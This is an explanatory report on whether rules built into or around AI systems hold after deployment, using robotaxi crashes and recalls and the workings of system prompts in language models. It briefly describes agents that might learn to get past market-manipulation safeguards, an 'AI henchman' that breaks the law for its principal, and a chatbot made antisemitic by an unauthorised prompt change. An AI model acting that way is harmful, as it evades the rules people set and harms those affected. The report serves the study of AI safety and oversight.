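# Whether programmed prohibitions on AI systems hold after deployment

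## What is a programmed prohibition, and when does it hold?

A programmed prohibition is any rule that the makers or users of an AI system put in or around it to keep it from doing a certain thing. For example, a driverless taxi in the United States must stay stopped while a school bus ahead has its stop arm out, and a language model that clears up a company's old files may be told to delete nothing until someone approves. Both rules are simple, but whether they hold after deployment depends a good deal on how each system takes in the rule and the situation.

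### How a driving system and a language model work

An automated driving system (ADS) is the set of sensors and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data. Perception turns the data into a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds, such as a stationary bus twenty metres ahead. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning uses those estimates to pick a path and a speed, control turns the plan into steering and braking, and the cycle repeats. *LLM4AD* (2024), a review of language models in driving, contrasts this modular design with end-to-end systems, in which engineers optimise the whole process at once. In a modular system, an engineer can write a prohibition such as "do not proceed" into the planner, where it acts on whatever list perception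 produces, whereas a pure end-to-end network has no separate planner to write it into.

A language model takes the text so far, computes which piece of text is likely to come next, adds a piece, and repeats. The text it can take into account at one time is its context window. The company that runs the application places its rules at the start of that window, in the system prompt, and the user's messages follow. The rules are written in ordinary prose. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes one from the system prompt of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, which is to treat export controls like any other political topic and keep personal opinions out of it. Such a rule is more text in the window, and no software converts it into a check that runs before each answer. It has force because developers train their models to rank instructions by source. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt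 Governance?*, describe the usual order as the model maker's rules first, then those of the firm that built the application, then the user's.

An agent is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps, for example by running commands or sending messages. The output of each command normally goes into the same context window as the prohibition, so after an hour's work a one-line prohibition may be accompanied by a hundred pages of logs.

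### Four ways to impose a prohibition

The school-bus rule can be a coded rule, meaning a prohibition written in conventional software. A few lines in the planner keep the speed at zero while the list of objects contains a bus with its stop arm out. Given the same list, those lines always do the same thing.

A trained constraint exists only as a tendency of the model, and no line of code states the prohibition. To train a model not to help build weapons, for example, developers show it many requests for such help and reward refusals until it refuses most of them, including requests with new wording.

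A stated rule is a prohibition that the model receives as text from the system prompt or the user, such as "delete nothing until I approve". Its main appeal is that anyone can write one in a minute. It also depends on training, since a model not trained to follow instructions would have no particular tendency to obey the rule.

An external limit is a restriction that something other than the model enforces. For example, an administrator gives the file-clearing agent an account without permission to delete, or a taxi operator locks certain streets out of the route map. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) separates properties of the model, such as output accuracy, from guarantees of the surrounding system, such as a hard cap on spending, which must hold whatever any single component does. Coded rules and external limits are easy to confuse because both are usually ordinary software. A coded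 rule is part of the driving system's decision and depends on the perception data it receives, whereas an external limit restricts what can happen regardless of the decision.

### Five conditions

A prohibition holds reliably only if five conditions are all true, though an external limit can make some of them trivial. For example, if an AI system's account cannot delete anything, the system does not need to recognise a deletion.

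First, the rule has to cover the case. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) explains why laws written for people may have gaps when applied to AI systems. Some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For instance, large numbers of agents could learn to get past the mechanisms that keep human traders from manipulating a market. Narrower rulebooks have gaps too. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Mary Cummings recounts how the US Air Force lost an MQ-9 drone in 2023 after a Russian jet flew close, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rules for protecting itself in that situation.

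Next, the system has to recognise when the prohibition applies. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, wrote to developers about driverless cars that had driven into active emergency scenes. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), the letter listed failures to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. A rule against entering an emergency scene cannot stop a car whose software has not recognised one. A failure of this sort contributed to the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) names both this error, missing an obstacle, and the opposite one, detecting an obstacle that does not exist. Similarly, a language-model agent told to delete nothing has to recognise that moving files to a folder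 that empties itself overnight will delete them.

Priority means that the rule outranks competing goals, such as a taxi's goal of reaching its destination or an agent's goal of finishing its task. Several studies in the review by Neumann and colleagues suggest that models keep more reliably to values fixed in advance, such as helpfulness, than to values a user has defined, so a user's prohibition may be less likely to hold when it conflicts with helpfulness. A rule can also fail even when no goals conflict. In *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026), a full written procedure made a model with 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) worse at its work, while a single sentence telling it to verify its writes helped. The paper's explanation is that a small model runs short of capacity when it has to hold the procedure and do the task at once.

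The next step is execution, where the action has to match the decision. A car may plan to stop but brake too late for a wet road. An agent may set out to delete one approved folder but run a command whose pattern also matches three others. Cummings notes that researchers disagree on whether generative models can check that they have carried out a task correctly. If they cannot, such an error may go unnoticed until a person finds it.

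The last condition is durability, which means that all this stays true when the system or its surroundings change. A school district may buy buses that look different from the ones in the training data. The rule itself may also change. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, frequently made antisemitic comments. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces these comments to an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. xAI's August 2025 risk framework described no measures to prevent such changes.

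A system can be quite good at every step and still break a simple rule fairly often, because a failure at any step can break the rule. Suppose (the figures are invented) that coverage, recognition, priority and execution each succeed 99 percent of the time when the steps before have succeeded. All four then succeed about 96 percent of the time (0.99⁴), so the prohibition can fail up to about 4 percent of the time. The actual failure rate may be lower, since a car that overlooks a school bus may still stop for the vehicle in front of it.

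### What it means for a prohibition to hold

The violation rate is the number of times the system broke the prohibition divided by the number of occasions on which the prohibition applied. The rate that matters is the one under real conditions of use, including bad weather, hurried users and long sessions. "Never" means a rate of zero, and "rarely" means a rate above zero that someone has judged low enough. "Less often than a person" compares the system's rate with a person's, so a system can meet that standard with a high rate if the person's rate is higher.

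People often confuse a system's overall safety record with whether it obeys a particular prohibition. In February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee that the company's driving system was 10 times less likely than human drivers in the same places to be in a crash with serious injury or worse. SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics* reports this claim alongside a CBS News count of at least 24 failures to yield to school buses in Austin within a year. Both figures can be true. Peña's is the company's own and concerns crashes, while the CBS count shows that the cars have sometimes broken one particular prohibition. Neither is a violation rate, which would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met. Comparing that rate with people's would also require knowing how often Austin's human drivers pass stopped school buses.

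The right standard depends on the harm. Breaking a rule less often than a person does seems fair for most traffic rules, because without the robotaxi a person would be driving. That standard seems much too weak for a rule against helping to build a weapon that could kill thousands, because one violation may be enough to cause that harm. Even if testing finds no violations, it can only put an upper limit on the violation rate, not prove that the system will never break the rule.

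Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, based on an interview with the head of NHTSA, that the agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests to measure performance. GovAI has proposed something similar for language models. Developers would regularly report how well a model keeps to its written specification, including results from after its release.

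### The dispute over firm rules

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the most developed case for building safety on rules. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes posts, above all in government, should refuse illegal actions even when the people they serve order them. Government is the hard case because immunity doctrines often protect officials and the state from liability after the fact. Earlier legal scholars tended to imagine engineers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is out of date, since language models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability, and they want agents with a general motivation to obey the law. They contrast such agents with the "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal. Like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, the henchman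 complies only as long as compliance is useful.

Reading the law as text should help a lot with coverage, because the agent is no longer confined to cases that an engineer foresaw, but it does much less for priority. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training techniques give no strong guarantee and frequently fail in leading models, and they do not demand perfect obedience to every law. They argue that agents *should* follow the law and propose research to achieve this. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want someone to verify an agent's obedience before it receives government power.

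In *AI Needs a Ten Commandments*, Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asks for only a handful of absolute rules that a welder and a senator could both recite, among them "Do not deceive" and "Do not cause harm". He makes a good point that people notice a breach more easily when they know the rule. But he also writes that the technology to enforce such rules already exists, and then, a paragraph later, that agents do not always stay within their developers' constraints. It is hard to see how both can be right. Short rules are also hard to apply, since "do not cause harm" covers nearly everything and leaves the system to recognise what counts as harm.

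Advocates of "red lines" only partly belong in this group. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) calls for governments to ban whole kinds of AI system and use, such as social scoring, much as a US agency banned lawn darts in 1988. Such a ban binds companies and officials. It must be enforced, but it doesn't depend on a model following a rule, so someone who doesn't trust programmed prohibitions can still support it. Cummings, for example, called for a moratorium on using generative AI to control weapons.

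Doubters point out that an instruction may not have its intended effect. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers for claims about what system prompts can achieve and found that the claims contradict one another. Some papers report fewer unsafe outputs when the prompt spells out values, while others report models that stay unsafe despite explicit safety directives. A US executive order and a European code of practice already treat system prompts as something to govern. The review did not measure violation rates, so it does not show how often stated rules fail, but it gives reason not to infer a system's behaviour from its prompt. In a later essay, *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) warn that regulators who check wording will end up certifying what a developer intended. They still see a use for prompts as records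 of design choices, but want outputs tested as well.

Cummings's doubts go deeper, and they come from cars. She is an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former Navy pilot who spent a period as NHTSA's senior safety adviser, and she set out her argument in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

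1. Self-driving cars and language models work on the same principle: both use statistics from training data to guess what comes next, whether a steering input or a word.
2. Systems of this kind do well when the situation resembles their training data. When it does not, they fail in ways that are hard to predict, and they cannot assess whether their own estimates are good enough.
3. Nobody can model every situation in advance, so unfamiliar ones will keep turning up in use.
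4. Cars on public roads have shown such failures again and again, including sudden braking for no visible reason.
5. Therefore language models and other generative AI will show them too, and regulators should set limits themselves and not leave safety to the companies.

Cummings says that drones follow rules very reliably but have trouble when no stored rule matches the situation and they need judgment. Applied to prohibitions, her argument mostly concerns whether a rule covers the situation and whether the system recognizes that the rule applies.

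The evidence from cars is fairly strong. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, sorts self-driving crashes in California in 2023 into four groups. In half of the crashes, another driver ran into a self-driving car that had braked, possibly for an obstacle that was not there. A third involved unexpected actions by other road users, 10 percent involved missed detections, and 7 percent involved bad plans based on a correct picture of the scene. She also places Waymo's school-bus violations in this last group. Developers had anticipated only the two smallest groups. The largest group is partly an inference from the fact that rear-end collisions make up about 30 percent of crashes by human drivers, and the cause of the false detections remains unknown.

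The argument is weaker when extended to language models. Calling it "the same principle" is loose, because Cummings herself notes that self-driving cars do not, at least for now, contain generative AI, and a chatbot has no obvious counterpart to a planner with coded rules. Many of her figures on language models also come from tests of GPT-4, such as a success rate of roughly 12 percent at planning without significant human help, and newer models are far more capable. The premise about unfamiliar situations may still hold for them, but the old scores cannot settle whether it does. The argument also gives no failure rate, and anyone deciding whether to rely on a prohibition needs to know whether the system fails unpredictably once in ten occasions or once in a million.

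## How can a self-driving car break a rule that is in its software?

A self-driving car's coded rules act on a list of nearby objects produced by its perception software. If the list is wrong, the car can do what a rule forbids even though the rule runs as its programmers intended. For example, the rule "do not drive into a person's path" does not protect a pedestrian whom the list omits or wrongly shows as standing still in the next lane.

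A self-driving car's perception system can miss an object altogether, but subtler errors can be just as harmful. The system can detect an object but misclassify it, which matters because the software uses an object's type to predict its behavior, for instance that a car will stay in its lane. The system can also lose an object's tracking history, the record of past positions that the software uses to calculate speed and direction. Without that record, a moving object looks stationary. Both errors happen in ordinary traffic, without anyone attacking the sensors.

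### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in unusual detail what the software did at each moment.

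The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then assigned most objects a goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in traffic. The system used the goal and the object's tracking history to predict a path, and if that path crossed the car's own, the car changed course or slowed down. "Other" objects had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the system might still predict from their speed that they would cross, provided it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's label changed, the system discarded its tracking history and started a new one.

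The label and predicted path that the system gave the woman changed as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
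| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough. But 2.5 seconds before impact, for instance, the list contained a bicycle riding along the next lane, which a car has no reason to brake for. She was actually walking across the road. Her successive positions would have shown this, but the system discarded them each time it gave her a new label. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer around her on the right, which would have suited a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. Three tenths of a second later, that plan was no longer possible.

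The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had not corrected this flaw even though its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, which triggered a second coded rule. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would need braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held back its brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but the system did not alert her. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. Uber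 had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

In Tempe, the one-second period ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

### Why recognition came too late

The timeline makes it possible to separate the perception failure from the decision to hold back the brakes. A speed of 44.8 mph is about 20 metres per second (m/s). Under constant braking, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

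20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

At 20 m/s the car needed 29 metres to stop, a distance it covers in about 1.4 seconds, so full braking had to start at least 1.4 seconds before it would reach her. Recognition at 1.2 seconds was too late. The car had slowed slightly by then for an upcoming turn, which shortened its stopping distance to about 27 metres, but only about 22 metres of road remained.

The limit on how fast braking could build up reduces the margin further. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and a car that starts at 20 m/s travels about 26 metres in that time. Its total stopping distance is about 42 metres, which it would cover in a little over two seconds at its initial speed.

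If the system had predicted her path correctly 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was about 74 metres away, the car could have stopped easily, with average braking of less than 3 m/s², and the emergency rule would not have applied. The perception failure was therefore enough to create the emergency.

Uber's braking design then made the emergency worse, and rough figures show that both the one-second delay and the limits on braking mattered. If Uber had removed the delay but kept the limits, the car would probably still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph. But the car could brake harder than the limits allowed. The Tempe police estimated that it could average 0.92 g on that road, about 9 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of roughly 21 metres. If it had immediately braked that hard, it might have stopped just short of her, or hit her at low speed because brakes take a moment to reach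 full force.

Volvo, which built the car, had equipped it with emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched this off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies feared that the two radar systems would interfere with each other, and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated how its braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system began to brake 1.4 seconds before the expected impact. In 17 of the simulations, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real result might have been worse.

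The delay was a programmed prohibition. It kept the car from braking hard at the first sign of an emergency, because Uber worried that false alarms would set off extreme manoeuvres. This was a reasonable worry. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. NTSB does not say how many followed needless braking, but Cummings's figures on California crashes suggest that false alarms can cause this kind of collision. In Tempe, the car followed the rule against sudden braking exactly as written, and in doing so broke the more important rule against hitting people.

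NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than either of these, as the probable cause. She was distracted by her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or at least make it less severe. NTSB also faults Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. The car was a test vehicle whose designers expected it to fail sometimes and relied on a person to catch the failures. The crash is therefore good evidence of how a rule can go unused, but not of how often that happens in a finished system.

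Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. It also let the car brake as hard as the software permits to lessen the impact of a crash it cannot avoid, and left Volvo's warning and emergency braking switched on. The software can still mislabel an object, but the mistake is less dangerous when the history is kept. If an object has moved steadily sideways for three seconds, its history shows that it is crossing the road, even if the software has wrongly labeled it a bicycle.

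### The Cruise crash

More than five years later, a robotaxi with no one inside badly injured a pedestrian in San Francisco, in part because its software misjudged what kind of collision had just happened. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, owned the car and commissioned an outside investigation, for which the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. This account follows *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), in which Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, draws his own lessons from the findings.

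On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing against the signal when oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the lane next to the robotaxi's. A human driver in a Nissan hit her, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car, and later fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped less than two seconds after the impact.

About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. Its front bumper had touched her first, but the collision software had classed the event as a side impact. The car's rule after a side impact was to pull over and reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. Pulling over makes sense when another car has scraped a door, but the woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

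The car eventually stopped because a wheel slipped, not because it had recognised her. Her body was holding back the wheel, and the slip triggered a mode in which the car gradually comes to a halt. Without the slip, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

The software determined the type of collision from the objects it had been tracking just before impact. It had stopped tracking the woman steadily two seconds before impact and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before. The car's body also blocked much of the lidar's view near the bumper. After the impact, a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the system detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. An error in the car's map also helped trigger the pullover.

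Exponent identified no hardware or software fault, but the car's design could still be inadequate. Each part can meet its specification even if the specification doesn't cover the situation the car encountered. Koopman calls such gaps "functional insufficiencies."

One part of the design worked better than Uber's. When the system no longer detected the woman as a person, it still detected something in the road ahead, treated it as a possible person, and braked. Uber's software did not take this precaution with objects it classified as "other". But the car braked late. If it had braked when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, it would have avoided her completely.

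The car may also have broken a traffic rule before anything went wrong. While the woman was in the crosswalk in front of it, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman argues that the acceleration was inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed. A lawyer could dispute this, because the law also allows "any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian. This is a different kind of failure from the one in Tempe, since the car tracked the pedestrian accurately and accelerated anyway.

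People disagree about how much the software was to blame. The law firm that led Cruise's investigation stressed that none of this would have happened without the Nissan. Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect a car to track a pedestrian through such an event, and the phrase "insane hypothetical" appears in the record. Koopman replies that robotaxis will keep encountering problems caused by others and must respond reasonably to most of them. The Cruise car had tracked the woman's movements from the start, and its camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her.

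Koopman's case is strongest on the decision to move again. A car does not need to track a person perfectly to stay stopped after hitting something that might have been one. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would not have continued without checking. Koopman would have required the car to get at least the approval of Cruise's remote staff before moving. They connected within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, but the car was already pulling over by then. A stopped robotaxi can block traffic and emergency vehicles, and Cruise had already clashed with the city over both, but that seems a small problem next to the risk of driving with a person under the car.

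### An officer disappears from view

A Waymo recall in November 2026 concerns a similar loss of information, although Waymo's cars are newer and have driven far more without anyone at the wheel. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car reached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand, and it stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer and the intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an enthusiast site's summary of the recall filing. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms that the officer was temporarily out of view.

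A crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* probably describes the same event, though the exact date is blacked out. It describes a Waymo car that stopped where police were directing traffic in Austin in May 2026, then drove into the intersection. The car was travelling at 8 mph, and nobody reported an injury.

A human driver understands that an officer's order to stop applies until the officer waves the car on, even if a passing truck blocks the view. Software that only checks, many times a second, whether an officer is signalling "stop" will no longer detect the signal once the truck arrives. To follow the order properly, it has to remember the order until the officer releases the car. The published accounts do not describe Waymo's code, so this explanation is an inference, but the car behaved as one would expect if its rule depended on what was visible at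 that moment.

If the software stores an officer's order, it also has to determine when that order no longer applies. Otherwise, if the officer leaves without waving the car on, the car will stay there indefinitely. According to AutoSpies, Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished in early November, about six months after the crash. The company filed the recall on 19 November.

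### Closed freeway lanes

The other recall Waymo filed that day concerned cars that had driven into closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the company's whole driverless fleet. Waymo had already recalled 3,871 vehicles in June for entering freeway construction zones, a defect it describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

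In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones that had been planned in advance. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the software gave priority to another hazard, a car could detect the cones and still drive between them.

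The remedy addressed both causes. A software update improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them more appropriately against other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and let remote staff help more. Cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software.

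The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), the last three happened three days after Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars operated so that they would encounter fewer freeway closures.

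There were thirteen incidents before the software update and eleven after it, so the update did not make the prohibition hold reliably. The similar counts don't show that the update had no effect, because the cars may have met many more closures in one period than in the other.

Self-driving cars have trouble perceiving road works correctly. Infobae explains that the cars rely on detailed maps made beforehand, and a sudden change to the road makes the map conflict with what the sensors detect. The car then has to interpret displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' gestures. Remote staff can help with ambiguous situations, but not always fast enough at freeway speed.

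In another incident, there were no cones. Police in California sometimes hold back freeway traffic by driving slowly from side to side across the lanes with their lights on, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. This "traffic break" creates an empty stretch ahead where crews can clear debris or deal with a crash. A Waymo car tried to get past one on Interstate 280 in San Francisco and briefly drove on the shoulder before police blocked it. The road beyond the patrol cars would have looked open, because only the way the police were driving showed that it was closed. Hogan says his first traffic break confused him too, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

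On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May. It will keep the ban until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

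Waymo suspended freeway service in the rest of the country the following week. It had no software fix ready when it filed the recall, so the only protection was to keep the cars off freeways, which does not depend on whether a car can recognise a cone.

Better recognition alone will not prevent every failure of this kind. In another recall, in May 2026, Waymo described cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross, and slowed down but did not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The software could already recognize that hazard. Cummings also attributes the school-bus recall to bad planning, so better recognition may not be enough there either.

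### The Tesla investigations

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, needs a driver who watches the road and can take over at any time. A crash can therefore involve both a software failure and a person who did not step in, as in Tempe. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, past cones, flares and emergency lights, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that nobody has independently confirmed that the system was active at impact.

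One of NHTSA's two larger investigations of FSD, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and driving in the wrong lane. According to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reposted in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the investigation initially covered 2.88 million vehicles and 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and collided with another vehicle. NHTSA also planned to examine how the system behaves at railway crossings.

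These reports don't establish why the cars ran the lights. Some owners complained that FSD failed to recognise the signal correctly, others that it did not come to a full stop. The repair would depend on the cause. A misread light would be a perception failure like the one in Tempe, but if a car read the light correctly and drove on, the fault would be in how its software prioritised or executed the rule.

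The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, the stage before NHTSA decides whether to look more closely. A year later, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* still listed it among the agency's actions and mentioned no upgrade or recall. By then, NHTSA had also opened a case to consider whether to investigate Tesla's robotaxis, which use the company's automated driving system, for speeding in school zones. The evidence was three videos and four incidents, with no reported crashes.

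The investigation into poor visibility has gone further. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after a Tesla with FSD on killed a pedestrian, and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In October 2026, Digital Trends still described the investigation as an engineering analysis.

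Tesla's FSD relies entirely on cameras, which glare, fog and dust can impair. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, it has a feature that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. A rule to warn the driver is only useful if the system can detect that its camera data has become unreliable. That can be difficult, because an empty road and a road where the cameras have missed a car can produce the same list of objects.

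In the nine crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver in time. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA suspects there were more such crashes, since gaps in Tesla's data made them hard to identify consistently. Tesla updated the warning feature after the pedestrian's death, but according to further analysis reported by Jalopnik, the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

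## Why did Waymo's robotaxis pass stopped school buses, and did the fix work?

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began passing stopped school buses more often, and the company traced the problem to one of its software updates. All 50 US states require vehicles to halt for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The case is a good test of whether a prohibition lasts because cameras on Austin's school buses kept recording what Waymo's cars did as the company changed the software twice in three months. The first change introduced the fault, and the second was meant to remove it.

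### How an update introduced the fault

Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars have features to keep them from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The features make sense, since a robotaxi that blocks a bus can delay dozens of people. To use them, the software has to judge what the other vehicle is trying to do, for example whether a bus needs room to pull out or has stopped to let children off.

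On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the intentions of other road users, and it was in wide use by mid-September. From then on, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

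These cars had already responded to the bus. A wrong prediction then set off the failure, but only because the software let the goal of clearing the way override the requirement to stay put. Of the five conditions for a prohibition to hold, only priority failed.

Waymo says that the older software already had the courtesy features and did not behave this way. Those features conflicted with the stopping rule only after the output of a third component, the prediction software, changed. Testing the stopping rule alone might not have revealed the fault. To catch it before release, Waymo would have had to check how the new predictions affected every rule that depended on them, and include a stopped school bus in the test scenes.

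The simplest rule, keeping the car's speed at zero while the stop arm is out, would still have worked after the update because it does not depend on predicting what the bus will do. Waymo's rule apparently worked differently. Waymo says the repaired software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus, which implies that the faulty version sometimes did. Exceptions can be useful, for example when a police officer waves traffic past a broken-down bus, but each one adds another way for a wrong prediction to make the car move when it should stay stopped.

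### Violations that the fault does not explain

Federal investigators first learned of the problem from a news report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the first investigation on 17 October, a Waymo car with no one at the wheel came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. The car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, passing close to students who were getting off, and drove down the road past the stop arm on the other side.

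Waymo said at the time that the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* If so, the car failed to recognise that the prohibition applied. The recall report dates the first known event caused by the ranking fault to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. According to the report, Waymo found this event through its own monitoring. The two descriptions may refer to different incidents, but if they refer to the same one, Waymo's explanation changed between October and December.

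The August release cannot account for every violation. Atlanta's public schools recorded six between May and early December, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Austin, the school district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign. That fits the fault well, because drivers halt at a stop sign and then go. But he also said that some cars did not stop at all before reaching the bus, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). Those cars may not have recognised the bus or its signals.

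Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin district alone had documented 19 violations by 20 November. Some of the violations that Waymo did not link to the fault may not have led to a citation it knew about, and some may have had a different cause. Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating "increased rates" of illegal passing, which suggests that the earlier rate was not zero. Fixing only the August fault would at best have returned the cars to that rate, but the new software also included other improvements to how the cars behaved around school buses.

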